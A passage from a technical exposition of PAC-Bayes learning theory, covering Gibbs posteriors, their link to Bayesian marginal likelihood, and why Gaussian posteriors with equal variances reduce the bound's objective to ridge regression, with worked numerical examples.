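R̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ = −(ln Z)/λ + KL(Q‖Q\*)/λ.

Only the last term on the right depends on Q. The smallest possible value of the objective is therefore −(ln Z)/λ, and any other posterior exceeds it by exactly KL(Q‖Q\*)/λ. For losses between 0 and 1, the linear bound at its minimum becomes

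R(Q\*) ≤ [ ln(1/Z) + ln(1/δ) ] / λ + λ/(8n).

Z is the prior average of exp(−λR̂(h)). It is close to 1 if most of the prior mass is on predictors with very low training error, and close to 0 if almost none of it is.

### A calculation with two predictors

*How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* has an example small enough to work out by hand, with 500 training examples and two predictors. One predictor makes no training errors and the other is wrong on half the examples. The prior gives each a probability of 1/2, δ is 0.05 and λ is 100 (the paper writes 0.01 because its λ is the inverse of the one used here).

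The unnormalised Gibbs weights are 0.5 for the perfect predictor and 0.5 e^(−50) for the poor one, which therefore has a posterior probability of about 2 × 10⁻²². The linear bound then has the following terms.

| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical risk of Q\* | 0.5 × 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.000 |
| KL term | ln 2 / 100 | 0.007 |
| Confidence term | ln 20 / 100 | 0.030 |
| Hoeffding term | 100 / (8 × 500) | 0.025 |
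| Bound on true risk | | 0.062 |

The prior has an average training error of 0.25 and a bound of 0.305. Learning reduces the bound to about a fifth of that, including a penalty of only 0.007 for moving from prior to posterior.

The paper compares this with a prior that puts all its mass on one predictor with a training error of 0.1. The posterior must then equal the prior, and the bound is 0.1 + 0.030 + 0.025 = 0.155. The first prior has a worse average error but gives a better bound. Its Z is about 1/2, because half its mass is on a perfect predictor, while the second prior has Z = e^(−10).

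Most of the 0.062 comes from the confidence and Hoeffding terms. For the same posterior, Catoni's bound gives 0.041 and the kl bound 0.015.

Here the Gibbs posterior is practically a single predictor. If the worse predictor had a training error of 0.02 instead of 0.5, it would keep 12% of the weight. The Gibbs posterior's objective would then be 0.0057, compared with 0.0069 for a posterior that puts all its weight on the perfect predictor. The difference (0.0013 before rounding the objectives) is KL(Q‖Q\*)/λ, where Q is the posterior with all its weight on the perfect predictor and Q\* is the Gibbs posterior.

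### When the Gibbs posterior is the Bayesian posterior

The Gibbs posterior looks like Bayes' rule with exp(−λR̂(h)) in place of the likelihood. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, showed when the two coincide. Let each h be a probabilistic model that assigns a probability (or density) p(y|x, h) to the label y, and let the loss be the negative log-likelihood, −ln p(y|x, h). Adding the losses over the training set gives

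nR̂(h) = −ln( the likelihood of all the labels under h ).

With λ = n, exp(−λR̂(h)) is therefore the likelihood, and Q\* is the Bayesian posterior. Z is the likelihood averaged over the prior, which is called the evidence or marginal likelihood. The smallest value of nR̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P) is −ln Z.

For example, suppose one forecaster always says the chance of rain is 90%, and another always says 50%. It rains on 8 days out of 10. The likelihoods are 0.9⁸ × 0.1² ≈ 0.0043 and 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098. With equal prior weights, Bayes' rule and the Gibbs formula both give the first forecaster a weight of 0.815, and −ln Z is 5.94.

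For one model with a fixed prior, the marginal likelihood Z is a constant, so the learner can't maximise it. Minimising the bound maximises the marginal likelihood only when the learner is choosing between models. Suppose there are L models, each with its own prior, and the learner computes the best posterior for each. A union bound replaces δ by δ/L, which adds (ln L)/n to each model's bound. If the other constants are the same for all the models, the model with the lowest bound has the highest marginal likelihood. Germain and colleagues also show that averaging over the models gives a tighter bound than selecting one, because the sum of the L marginal likelihoods replaces the largest of them.

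All of this is algebra and holds for any negative log-likelihood. The guarantee on true risk needs more, because a model that gives the observed label a probability near zero has an enormous loss. The simplest sufficient condition is that the loss always lies between two known numbers a and b. The prior can enforce this by giving zero probability to every h that violates it. The bound at λ = n is then

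R(Q\*) ≤ [ ln(1/Z) + ln(1/δ) ] / n + (b − a)²/8.

The 2016 paper has 1/2 in place of 1/8, which is valid but looser. The last term does not shrink with more data. In the rain example, a = 0.105 and b = 2.303, and the bound is 0.594 + 0.300 + 0.603 ≈ 1.50. This bound is useless, because a forecaster who always says 50% has a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 whatever the weather. With unlimited data and rain on 80% of days, the bound would still only fall to 1.15. Taking λ = √n makes the last term shrink to zero as n grows, but Q\* is then no longer the Bayesian posterior.

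Germain and colleagues also cover unbounded losses whose large values are rare enough. Their weakest condition, called sub-gamma, is that for all t between 0 and 1/c,

ln( the expectation of exp( t [R(h) − the loss of h on one example] ) ) ≤ t²s² / (2(1 − ct)),

with c below 1. The last term of the bound is then s²/(2(1 − c)). They take this expectation over both the example and a predictor from the prior, then multiply n such expectations together. The multiplication is valid if the inequality holds for each predictor separately, but not in general, because all n losses in R̂(h) come from the same h.

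Linear regression shows how much this matters. Suppose the loss is the squared loss, which equals the negative log-likelihood for Gaussian noise of variance 1/2 up to a constant. The inputs are Gaussian with variance v in every direction, the labels are linear in the inputs plus Gaussian noise, and the prior is Gaussian with mean zero and variance τ². Their condition allows any prior with 2vτ² < 1. But the theorem requires averaging over whole samples before averaging over the prior, and the constant M is then infinite whenever 2nvτ² > 1. A guarantee at λ = n therefore requires a prior variance that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. This means the ridge parameter α must be at least about nv, roughly the size of the eigenvalues of XᵀX, which shrinks the weights by half or more. The Bayesian posterior still minimises the objective exactly, but for ordinary priors this argument gives no finite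 bound on its true risk.

*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) argues that the link with PAC-Bayes does not justify selecting models by marginal likelihood when the goal is generalisation. High evidence gives a guarantee only for a model fixed in advance, and searching over many models adds the ln L penalty. The formal link also requires Q to be the Bayesian posterior, but practical PAC-Bayes methods use other choices of Q. These objections seem right. A simpler one is that the model with the lowest upper bound need not have the lowest risk. *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators* (2026) gives a more optimistic account. It treats models that fit the training data exactly, calls −ln Z the Bayes free energy, and points out that an approximation of it controls an upper bound on the true risk. To certify the risk, though, the approximation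 must not fall below the actual −ln Z.

### Why designers restrict the posterior

Z is a sum of two terms when there are two predictors, but an integral over d dimensions when the predictors have d weights. This integral has no closed form outside special cases such as Gaussian linear regression, and approximating it on a grid with ten values per weight would need 10¹⁰⁰ points when d = 100.

Markov chain Monte Carlo methods can sample from Q\* without knowing Z. They take a random walk through the weight vectors, using only ratios of probabilities to choose each step, and after enough steps the walk's position is distributed almost according to Q\*. Germain and colleagues objected in 2009 that nobody knows how many steps are enough, which leaves "no real control on the precision of the approximation". Alquier, Ridgway and Chopin (*On the properties of variational approximations of Gibbs posteriors*,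 2015) add that sampling is often too slow for large datasets.

Sampling also makes a risk certificate hard to compute. If the sampler stops early, the bound is still valid, but it applies to the distribution the sampler actually produces. Computing it requires the KL divergence of that distribution from the prior, which is usually unknown. Even for a perfect sampler, the KL divergence contains ln Z.

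One can estimate ln Z by sampling from the Gibbs posterior Q\* at many values of λ. The derivative of −ln Z with respect to λ is the posterior's training loss, R̂(Q\*), so −ln Z is the area under the curve of that loss from 0 to the chosen λ. In the two-predictor example, the curve starts at 0.25 and falls quickly towards zero, and the area under it is ln 2. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (*Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, 2025) use this to explain why a network that can fit random labels may still generalise on real ones. At large λ the training loss is near zero in both cases, but on real labels it already falls at small λ, so the area is smaller.

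Maurer and colleagues sampled with Langevin methods, which are gradient descent with Gaussian noise added at each step. The convergence guarantees for these methods are too weak here. The smallest network had 392,500 weights, and even with favourable guesses for the unknown constants, the guarantees required step sizes of about 10⁻⁷. They instead rescaled their estimates using random labels, for which the true error in a two-class problem is known to be 1/2. The results were slightly above the test error in all the cases they tried, but they depend on an unproved assumption that sampling distorts the KL divergence equally for real and random labels.

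Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, found a way to get a valid bound without waiting for the sampler to converge. Suppose the process starts with a draw from P and would leave Q\* unchanged if it ever reached it. Let Q_t be its distribution at time t. A version of the second law of thermodynamics shows that KL(Q_t‖Q\*) never rises above its starting value, KL(P‖Q\*). By the identity above, the objective at Q_t is then no larger than at P, which rearranges to

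KL(Q_t‖P) ≤ λ [ R̂(P) − R̂(Q_t) ].

This weakens the 2009 objection, at least for Langevin training as the step size goes to zero. But the upper limit on KL can still be high. Suppose that the average loss is 0.5 under the prior and 0 after training. With n = 10,000 and λ = 1,000, the square-root bound is 0.16. With λ = n, it is just over 0.5, which is no better than the error rate of random guessing in a two-class problem.

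### What a restricted family costs

The usual alternative is to choose a family of distributions that are easy to handle and minimise the objective within it, which statisticians call a variational approximation. By the identity above, the best member of the family has the smallest KL(Q‖Q\*), and the restriction raises the objective by exactly that divergence divided by λ. The learner can find this member without computing Z, because Z does not depend on Q, but without Z it usually cannot tell how large the increase is.

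A mean-field family treats the weights, or blocks of them, as independent. The learner can then update one block at a time while holding the others fixed. A parametric family, such as the Gaussians, has a fixed functional form and a finite number of parameters to optimise.

Alquier and colleagues proved that the restriction often doesn't change the rate at which the risk approaches the best achievable risk as n grows. This requires the family to contain a distribution whose KL divergence from a Gibbs distribution based on the true risk, divided by λ, shrinks at that rate. They verified this for problems including classification, ranking and matrix completion. The rate leaves out constant factors, though, which can determine whether a certificate is useful at a particular n.

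In *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, Ujváry, Flamich and colleagues (2023) measured how much looser the bound becomes when the posterior is restricted to a Gaussian with independent weights. They trained small neural networks with this restricted posterior on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. The binary task is to tell odd digits from even ones. They then sampled from the Gibbs posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses gradients to take long steps, and estimated ln Z by the area method.

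| Task and posterior | Training error | KL/n | Certificate | Conservative certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even, Gaussian | 0.096 | 0.011 | 0.164 | 0.164 |
| Odd or even, Gibbs | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.108 | 0.118 |
| Ten digits, Gaussian | 0.124 | 0.020 | 0.207 | 0.207 |
| Ten digits, Gibbs | 0.065 | 0.033 | 0.176 | 0.188 |

The Gibbs posterior moves further from the prior than the Gaussian does, and the reduction in training error outweighs the increase in KL divergence. On the binary task, the Gaussian certificate is 5.6 percentage points worse, or 4.6 on the conservative estimate. Part of that gap may come from the optimiser missing the best Gaussian rather than from the Gaussian family itself. The Gibbs figures depend on assumptions about the samples that Ujváry and colleagues could support with diagnostics but not fully verify. The Gaussian posterior needs no such assumptions,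 because its KL divergence from a Gaussian prior has an exact formula and a computer can draw independent samples from it.

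## Why equal-variance Gaussians give ridge regression

Restricting the posterior to a Gaussian raises the minimum of the linear objective, but it gives the KL term an exact formula. If the prior and posterior have the same variance in every direction, this formula reduces to a multiple of the squared distance between their means. For a linear predictor with squared loss, minimising the objective then gives exactly the ridge weights.

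### The divergence between two Gaussians

Suppose the predictor has d weights. Let the prior P be a Gaussian with mean w0 and covariance matrix S0, and let the posterior Q be a Gaussian with mean w and covariance matrix S. A covariance matrix has the variance of each weight on its diagonal and the covariances between weights elsewhere. Then

KL(Q‖P) = ½ [ (w − w0)ᵀS0⁻¹(w − w0) + tr(S0⁻¹S) − d + ln( det S0 / det S ) ],

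where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and det is its determinant. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, use the formula for the case S0 = σ²I and S = σ²R.

| Term inside the bracket | Meaning | Value when S = S0 = σ²I |
|---|---|---|
| (w − w0)ᵀS0⁻¹(w − w0) | Squared distance between the means, in units of the prior's standard deviation | ‖w − w0‖²/σ² |
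| tr(S0⁻¹S) | Total posterior variance relative to the prior's | d |
| −d | Offset that makes KL zero when Q equals P | −d |
| ln(det S0 / det S) | How much more volume the prior covers than the posterior | 0 |

With equal variances, the trace cancels the offset and the logarithm is zero. What remains is

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w0‖² / (2σ²).

This case is also easy to check from the definition of KL. The two densities have the same normalising constant, so the logarithm of Q/P at a weight vector u is (‖u − w0‖² − ‖u − w‖²)/(2σ²). Under Q, the average of ‖u − w0‖² is ‖w − w0‖² + dσ², and the average of ‖u − w‖² is dσ². The dσ² terms cancel, leaving a KL of ‖w − w0‖²/(2σ²). Moving one weight one prior standard deviation from its prior mean therefore adds ½ to the KL, and moving it three adds 4.5. Swapping P and Q usually changes the KL, but it doesn't here.

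If P and Q share some other covariance matrix Σ, the last three terms still sum to zero and the KL is ½(w − w0)ᵀΣ⁻¹(w − w0). This is the penalty in generalised Tikhonov regularisation, which penalises movement away from w0 more in some directions than in others. Suppose two weights each have a prior variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Starting from w0, raising both by 1 adds about 0.53 to the KL, but raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 adds 10. A designer who expects neighbouring weights to be similar can build that expectation into Σ.

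The variances can also be unequal, as long as the learner fixes both before training. With σ_P² for the prior and σ_Q² for the posterior,

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w0‖²/(2σ_P²) + (d/2) [ σ_Q²/σ_P² − 1 − ln(σ_Q²/σ_P²) ].

The second term does not depend on w, so it does not change the minimiser, but it can make the certificate too loose to be useful. With 1,000 weights and a posterior standard deviation half the prior's, the term is 500 × (0.25 − 1 + ln 4), or about 318 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural). With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the penalty in the square-root bound is then at least 0.40, even if w = w0.

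### Adding squared loss

A linear predictor with weights u predicts u·x. Draw u from Q by adding Gaussian noise of variance σ² to each component of w. The prediction error is then y − w·x minus a noise term with mean zero and variance σ²‖x‖². Squaring and averaging gives

expected loss = (y − w·x)² + σ²‖x‖².

The cross term vanishes because the noise has mean zero. The noise raises the loss by an amount that depends on the input but not on w. Averaging over the training set and adding KL/λ gives the linear objective,

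‖y − Xw‖²/n + ‖w − w0‖²/(2λσ²) + a constant.

Multiplying by n turns this into the ridge objective with

α = n / (2λσ²).

The match is exact for every dataset and every positive λ and σ. A weaker KL penalty (larger λ) or a wider prior (larger σ²) gives a smaller α. The formula for α also depends on how the loss is defined. If the loss is half the squared error, as in Pitas and Arbel (2022), *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes*, α is n/(λσ²). With a shared covariance Σ, the noise term xᵀΣx still does not depend on w, and (n/(2λ))Σ⁻¹ replaces αI in the ridge solution.

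For example, suppose a model with a single weight is trained on three examples with inputs 1, 2, 3 and labels 1, 2, 2. If w0 = 0, σ² = 0.5 and λ = 3, then α = 3/(2 × 3 × 0.5) = 1. The sum of squared inputs is 14 and the sum of input times label is 11, so the ridge weight is 11/(14 + 1) = 11/15 ≈ 0.733. Least squares gives 11/14 ≈ 0.786.

| Weight w | Mean squared error of w | Noise term | KL/λ | Objective |
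|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the prior mean) | 3.000 | 2.333 | 0 | 5.333 |
| 11/15 (ridge) | 0.132 | 2.333 | 0.179 | 2.644 |
| 11/14 (least squares) | 0.119 | 2.333 | 0.206 | 2.658 |

The noise term is the same in every row, so it does not affect the choice of w. But it is nearly eighteen times the ridge weight's error, so the randomised predictor has an average squared error of 2.47 on the training set, only a little better than the 3.00 from always predicting zero. The PAC-Bayes objective therefore has a poor value here, even though ridge regression gives a good weight.

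### The unrestricted posterior has the same mean

The equal-variance family was a choice made for convenience, so the ridge solution might seem to depend on it. For squared loss it doesn't. With the same prior, the Gibbs posterior has a density proportional to

exp( −‖u − w0‖²/(2σ²) − (λ/n)‖y − Xu‖² ).

The exponent is quadratic in u, so this is a Gaussian, and its mean is the u that makes the exponent largest. Multiplying the exponent by −n/λ gives the ridge objective again, with α = n/(2λσ²). The covariance of the Gibbs posterior is

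σ² (I + XᵀX/α)⁻¹,

which is narrow in directions where the inputs vary a lot and close to σ²I in directions where they hardly vary. Germain and colleagues derive this posterior for λ = n with the negative log-likelihood as the loss. Their σ² is the variance of the label noise, not of the weights. In the notation used here, Bayesian regression with label noise of variance s² corresponds to λ = n/(2s²).

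In the example, the Gibbs posterior Q\* has mean 11/15 and variance 1/30, while the equal-variance posterior Q has variance 1/2. Using Q\* instead of Q reduces the noise term from 2.333 to 0.156. The KL divergence to the prior increases from 0.538 to 1.425 because Q\* is much narrower than the prior. The objective falls from 2.644 to 0.762, and the difference of 1.882 equals KL(Q‖Q\*)/λ. Assuming equal variances therefore leaves the learned weights unchanged but may make the certificate much looser.

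The calculation by Germain and colleagues also shows how the objective divides once the covariance is optimal. When the objective is multiplied by λ, the noise contributes ½ tr( XᵀX(XᵀX + αI)⁻¹ ), where the trace is what statisticians use as the effective number of parameters in ridge regression. The trace term of the KL contributes ½ tr( α(XᵀX + αI)⁻¹ ). The matrices inside the two traces add up to the identity, so the two contributions always total d/2. In the example the traces are 14/15 and 1/15, so the data determine the weight almost completely.

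Between these two cases is a posterior with one learned variance for all directions. Pitas and Arbel use this family in a study of Bayesian neural networks, with the mean held fixed. For the squared loss used here, their calculation gives

1/σ_Q² = 1/σ_P² + 2λT/(nd),

where T is the sum of all squared inputs. The formula does not contain w, so the learner can find the mean and the variance separately, and the mean is again the ridge solution. It uses the prior's variance, α = n/(2λσ_P²).

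### Every such bound selects a point on the ridge path

The derivation so far uses the linear objective with a fixed λ. Other bounds combine empirical risk and KL nonlinearly, but this changes only the value of α.

Suppose a bound depends on the posterior only through R̂(Q) and KL(Q‖P), and increases strictly with each. Let Q be N(w, σ²I), where w minimises the bound and lies at distance r from w0. Any weight vector within distance r of w0 that had a smaller squared training error would give a lower empirical risk and no higher KL, and so a smaller bound, which contradicts the choice of w. Therefore w is the best least-squares fit inside the ball of radius r around w0.

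Lagrange's method solves that constrained problem. At the solution, the gradient of the squared error must point directly against the gradient of the squared distance, so

Xᵀ(Xw − y) + α(w − w0) = 0

for some α ≥ 0. This is the ridge equation. As α goes from infinity down to zero, its solutions trace a curve from w0 to the least-squares fit, called the ridge path, and the bound selects a point on that curve. If the bound is smooth, the point is strictly between the ends unless w0 already fits as well as possible. A small step from w0 lowers the training error in proportion to its length but raises the KL only in proportion to the square of its length. Near the least-squares fit, the reverse holds for a step towards w0.

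Suppose there are two weights, with w0 = 0, least-squares weights (1, 1), and XᵀX diagonal with entries 9 and 1. Ridge with α = 1 gives (0.9, 0.5). The vector (0.5, 0.9) has the same length, so its KL is the same. But its sum of squared errors is 2.26 above the minimum, compared with 0.34 for (0.9, 0.5), so no bound of this kind is lower at (0.5, 0.9) than at (0.9, 0.5), whatever its constants.

At the bound's minimum, α equals n/(2σ²) times the ratio of the bound's rate of change with KL to its rate of change with empirical risk. For the linear bound this ratio is 1/λ, which gives the earlier formula. Cross-validation searches the same set of ridge solutions, so the two methods can differ only in the α they select.

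The argument fails if the bound uses something else about the posterior, such as the variance of its losses over the training examples. The argument also needs a bound that is valid for squared loss, which the square-root and kl bounds are not. The smallest of several linear bounds with different values of λ would work, if δ is divided among them and each one is valid for squared loss.

### Squared loss has no upper limit

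The algebra above shows that ridge regression minimises the objective, but not that the objective, plus constants, is an upper bound on the true risk. The linear bound requires a loss with a known upper limit, and squared loss with Gaussian weights has no upper limit.

Shalaeva, Fakhrizadeh Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression*, supply a bound for squared loss under strong assumptions about the data. As in the earlier bound by Germain and colleagues, the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and variance v in every direction, and the labels are w\*·x plus Gaussian noise, for some unknown true weights w\*. For any fixed u, the prediction errors are then Gaussian with variance R(u), so nR̂(u)/R(u) has a chi-squared distribution. The average of exp(−λR̂(u)) over samples is exactly (1 + 2λR(u)/n)^(−n/2), and the result is

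R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + Ψ ] / λ,

where Ψ is the logarithm of the average, over u drawn from P, of exp(λR(u)) / (1 + 2λR(u)/n)^(n/2).

Ψ does not depend on the posterior, so ridge regression still minimises the right-hand side. Computing the certificate is harder, because R(u) involves the true weights and the noise level, which are unknown. Upper bounds on the noise, on v and on the distance from w0 to w\* would be enough, since Ψ increases with each.

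A more serious problem is that Ψ is often infinite. For weight vectors far from w\*, exp(λR(u)) grows like exp(λv‖u‖²), while the density of the Gaussian prior shrinks like exp(−‖u‖²/(2σ²)). The average is finite only if λ < 1/(2vσ²). Substituting α = n/(2λσ²) turns this condition into

α > nv.

λ and σ no longer appear, so changing λ does not remove the obstacle found earlier at λ = n. The guarantee still covers only ridge regression that moves the weights at least about halfway from the least-squares fit to w0. In the three-example calculation, α was 1, but nv would be about 14. Raising α to 14 would lower the weight from 0.733 to 0.393.

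Shalaeva and colleagues show that Ψ goes to zero as n grows with λ fixed, which improves on the earlier bound by Germain and colleagues. The KL term stays at KL/λ, so the bound converges to the true risk only if λ grows too. They recommend letting λ grow with n, but a Gaussian prior of fixed variance eventually violates the condition on λ. Their simplified formula for showing convergence contains the average of exp(2λ²R(u)²/n) under the prior, which is infinite for every Gaussian prior. The argument works for a prior with bounded support, such as a Gaussian truncated to a ball around w0. The Gibbs posterior is then the earlier Gaussian truncated to the same ball, and the ridge weights are still its most probable point if they lie inside the ball. With λ = √n, both penalty terms vanish as n grows if the KL stays bounded.

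Pitas and Arbel found a similar limit on λ for linearised neural networks and called it pessimistic. For a network trained on house prices in King County, Washington, the limit kept λ far below n, and the bound was much too high to be useful. They therefore estimated the term corresponding to Ψ by sampling, which let them plot the bound for larger λ. Sampling can't show whether the term is finite, because an average of finitely many samples is finite even when the true average is not. They call their results oracle bounds, which depend on quantities that are usually unknown, and they do not bound the sampling error.

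### Clipping the loss

Another way to get a valid bound is to apply it to a clipped loss. McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, suggests replacing an unbounded loss with the smaller of the loss and a threshold c. Clipping makes learning less sensitive to outliers and brings the loss into the range that the standard theorems cover. However, the expected clipped loss is no longer quadratic in w, so the algebra that gives ridge regression no longer applies.

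Ridge regression survives in a slightly weaker role. The clipped loss is never larger than the squared loss, so the linear bound for the clipped loss remains valid if one replaces the clipped training loss by the ordinary one:

clipped R(Q) ≤ ‖y − Xw‖²/n + σ² × (the mean of ‖x‖² on the training set) + [ ‖w − w0‖²/(2σ²) + ln(1/δ) ]/λ + λc²/(8n).

Ridge regression with α = n/(2λσ²) minimises the right-hand side exactly. The only assumption about the data distribution is that the examples are independent, and α needs no lower limit. However, the certificate does not account for how far an error exceeds the threshold, so a predictor that is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount could have a small clipped risk and a very large squared risk.

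To see the size of the numbers, take 10,000 examples with ten inputs each. Scale every input vector to length 1, and suppose the vectors point evenly in all directions. Let w0 = 0, σ² = 0.01, λ = 2,000, c = 1 and δ = 0.05. Then α = 250, while the eigenvalues of XᵀX are about 1,000, so ridge shrinks the least-squares weights by a fifth. Suppose the ridge weights have length 1 and a mean squared error of 0.04 on the training set. The noise adds 0.01, the KL is 50, and the bound is

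0.04 + 0.01 + 0.0265 + 0.025 ≈ 0.102.

For Gaussian inputs of the same size, the result of Shalaeva and colleagues would require α above 1,000.

McAllester uses a different linear bound, which he attributes to Catoni's work. For a constant t > ½ that the learner fixes in advance,

R(Q) ≤ [ R̂(Q) + (tc/n)( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) ] / ( 1 − 1/(2t) ).

This is the same training objective with λ = n/(tc), so t = 5 corresponds to λ = 2,000 in the example. The certificate falls to 0.085, because this bound, like Catoni's, is tighter than the plain linear one when the error is small. McAllester also notes that large values of t help little, since restricting t to at most 10 raises the best bound by a factor of at most 20/19. In ridge regression, α = tc/(2σ²), so this restriction keeps α between c/(4σ²) and 5c/σ².

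### A strong guarantee for a different estimator

Audibert and Catoni (2018), in *Linear regression through PAC-Bayesian truncation*, prove a much stronger result for squared loss, but not for ridge regression. They compare a randomised predictor with the best predictor f\* in a bounded set of linear predictors. Suppose that no two predictors in the set ever differ by more than H, and that the expected squared error of f\* is at most s² at every input. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk is at most

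(2s + H)² [ 16.6d + 12.5 ln(2/δ) ] / n.

With d = 10, n = 10,000, s = H = 1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.19. The labels can have heavy tails (extreme values far more common than under a Gaussian) as long as their conditional variance is bounded. The inputs can be strongly correlated without making the bound worse.

Unlike ridge, the estimator behind this has a uniform prior on the bounded set, so there is no squared-norm penalty. Its posterior also compares predictors in pairs, using truncated differences of their losses. A Gibbs posterior weights each example through a factor e^(−W), where W is a scaled difference between two losses. Audibert and Catoni replace this factor with 1 − W + W²/2, which is nearly the same when W is small. When W is 100, the logarithm of the new factor is about 8.5 in size instead of 100, so a single extreme label can't dominate the result. They believe, but do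 not prove, that the ordinary Gibbs posterior cannot be robust to heavy tails. For labels with lighter tails, they prove a similar d/n rate for a Gibbs posterior with the uniform prior.

Neither result gives a practical replacement for ridge. The inequality bounds only the gap to the best linear predictor, whose own risk is unknown, so it does not certify the estimator's risk. Audibert and Catoni also write that computing a good approximation of their estimator "seems impossible", even when d is small. In their survey of earlier work, the general results they derive for ridge reach the d/n rate only under strong assumptions, although they cite a separate analysis of their own that does better.

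### The guarantee is for the noisy weights

A ridge user predicts with w, while a PAC-Bayes bound limits the risk of a predictor that adds fresh noise to w each time. For unclipped squared loss the gap between the two is harmless. The earlier calculation applies to new data as well, so

R(Q) = R(w) + σ² × (the expected value of ‖x‖²).

Any upper bound on R(Q) therefore also bounds the risk of the ridge weights, which is lower than the bound by at least the noise term. Germain and colleagues make the same point for every convex loss, using Jensen's inequality.

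That argument fails for a clipped loss, which is not convex, but a weaker one holds. The noise in a prediction is symmetric, so with probability one half it has the same sign as the error of w and makes that error larger. The average clipped loss of the noisy predictor is therefore at least half the clipped loss of w. In the case with 10,000 examples, a certificate of 0.085 for the randomised predictor gives one of 0.17 for the ridge weights.

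It is tempting to avoid all this by making σ tiny, so that the random predictor is practically the ridge predictor. The KL rules that out, because it contains 1/σ². With ‖w − w0‖ = 1, inputs of length 1 and λ = 2,000, the two costs are:

| σ² | Noise added to the loss | KL | KL/λ | Sum of noise and KL/λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.0025 | 0.103 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.025 | 0.035 |
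| 0.001 | 0.001 | 500 | 0.25 | 0.251 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 2.500 |

The sum reaches its minimum of 0.032 at σ² = ‖w − w0‖/√(2λ), which is about 0.016 here. As σ goes to zero, the sum grows without limit, so no certificate of this kind exists for the ridge weights alone. McAllester's lecture notes *Some Generalization Theory* (2017) describe such bounds as combining "weight norm regularization and ensemble regularization". Ridge regression has only the weight-norm part. Only the product λσ² affects α, so users of ridge regression can ignore σ as a separate quantity, but the certificate depends on λ and σ individually.

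### Other losses and other noise

Squared loss is quadratic, so its expected value splits into the loss at w and a separate noise term. With another loss, equal-variance Gaussians still give the Tikhonov penalty, but the noise changes the loss being minimised. For example, if the noise in a prediction has standard deviation 1, the expected absolute error rises from 0 to 0.80 when w makes no error, but only from 2 to 2.02 when w is off by 2. The noise smooths the sharp corner at zero and barely changes the loss for large errors. The standard deviation is σ‖x‖, so the amount of smoothing varies between examples. Minimising the bound is therefore different from minimising the mean absolute error plus a ridge penalty.

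McAllester's 2013 derivation of L2 regularisation (the usual name in machine learning for a squared-norm penalty) is an example of this. His prior and posterior have unit variance, and his penalty is ½‖w‖². He assumes that the predictor depends only on the direction of w, as a linear classifier does when it returns the sign of w·x. Setting σ = 1 then loses no generality, because rescaling the noise and the weights together doesn't change the predictions. A longer w doesn't make the predictions larger, but the same noise changes its direction less, so the penalty grows as the predictor becomes less random. For an input that lies exactly along w on the correct side, the chance of a wrong answer is 16% at length 1 and 0.1% at length 3, while the KL rises from 0.5 to 4.5. In regression, doubling w doubles every prediction, so the choice of σ matters.

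McAllester's dropout bound changes the noise instead of the loss. Dropout sets each weight to zero with probability p. If the prior and posterior both drop weights at the same rate and otherwise have unit-variance Gaussian noise, the KL is (1 − p)‖w‖²/2, which is still a ridge penalty but a smaller one. The noise from dropping weights depends on the weights themselves, and with squared loss it adds p(1 − p) times the sum of wⱼ²xⱼ² to the expected loss of an example. This second quadratic penalty is larger for inputs with larger values, so the result is a generalised ridge regression whose penalty depends on the data.

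Yi and colleagues take up correlated noise for neural network classifiers. Their prior is N(0, σ²I) and their posterior is N(w, σ²R), and they choose R to make the KL small. The noise must also, with probability at least one half, leave every output of the network within a quarter of the margin γ, a required gap between the score of the correct label and the other scores. A sensitivity matrix A limits how much a change in the weights can alter the outputs. After replacing the problem by a simpler upper bound, they find the optimum

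R = ( I + (16κ‖w‖²/γ²) AᵀA )⁻¹, with κ ≈ 4.05.

This has the same form as the covariance of the Gibbs posterior in ridge regression, with AᵀA in place of XᵀX. Both reduce the noise in directions where it increases the loss most. But the Gibbs covariance does not depend on w, which is why optimising w still gives the ridge solution there. The covariance found by Yi and colleagues depends on ‖w‖, and so does the part of the KL that was previously constant.

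Let σ² be set as Yi and colleagues propose, let aⱼ be the eigenvalues of AᵀA, and write bⱼ for 16κaⱼ‖w‖²/γ². With R = I, the KL is half the sum of the bⱼ, which is a multiple of ‖w‖² for a fixed A. With the optimal R, it is half the sum of ln(1 + bⱼ). A direction with bⱼ = 1 contributes 0.35 instead of 0.5, and one with bⱼ = 100 contributes 2.3 instead of 50. For large weights, the penalty grows with the logarithm of the norm, much more slowly than the Tikhonov penalty. The comparison is somewhat idealised, because A depends on the weights in a real network. The prior's variance must not depend on the trained weights, so Yi and colleagues have to base it on approximate values of the weights, which loosens the final bound.

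## Learning rules for linear classifiers

A linear classifier predicts one of two classes from the sign of w·x. With the zero-one loss, the standard bounds apply without clipping, but the training objective is no longer quadratic, so ridge regression does not minimise it exactly. In their 2009 paper on linear classifiers, Germain and colleagues derived learning rules to replace it.

### The objective from Catoni's bound

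Code the two labels as +1 and −1. Let the prior be a Gaussian with mean wp and the posterior a Gaussian with mean w, both with variance 1 in every direction. A weight vector v drawn from the posterior is w plus noise, so the quantity y(v·x)/‖x‖ is Gaussian with variance 1 and mean

a = y(w·x)/‖x‖.

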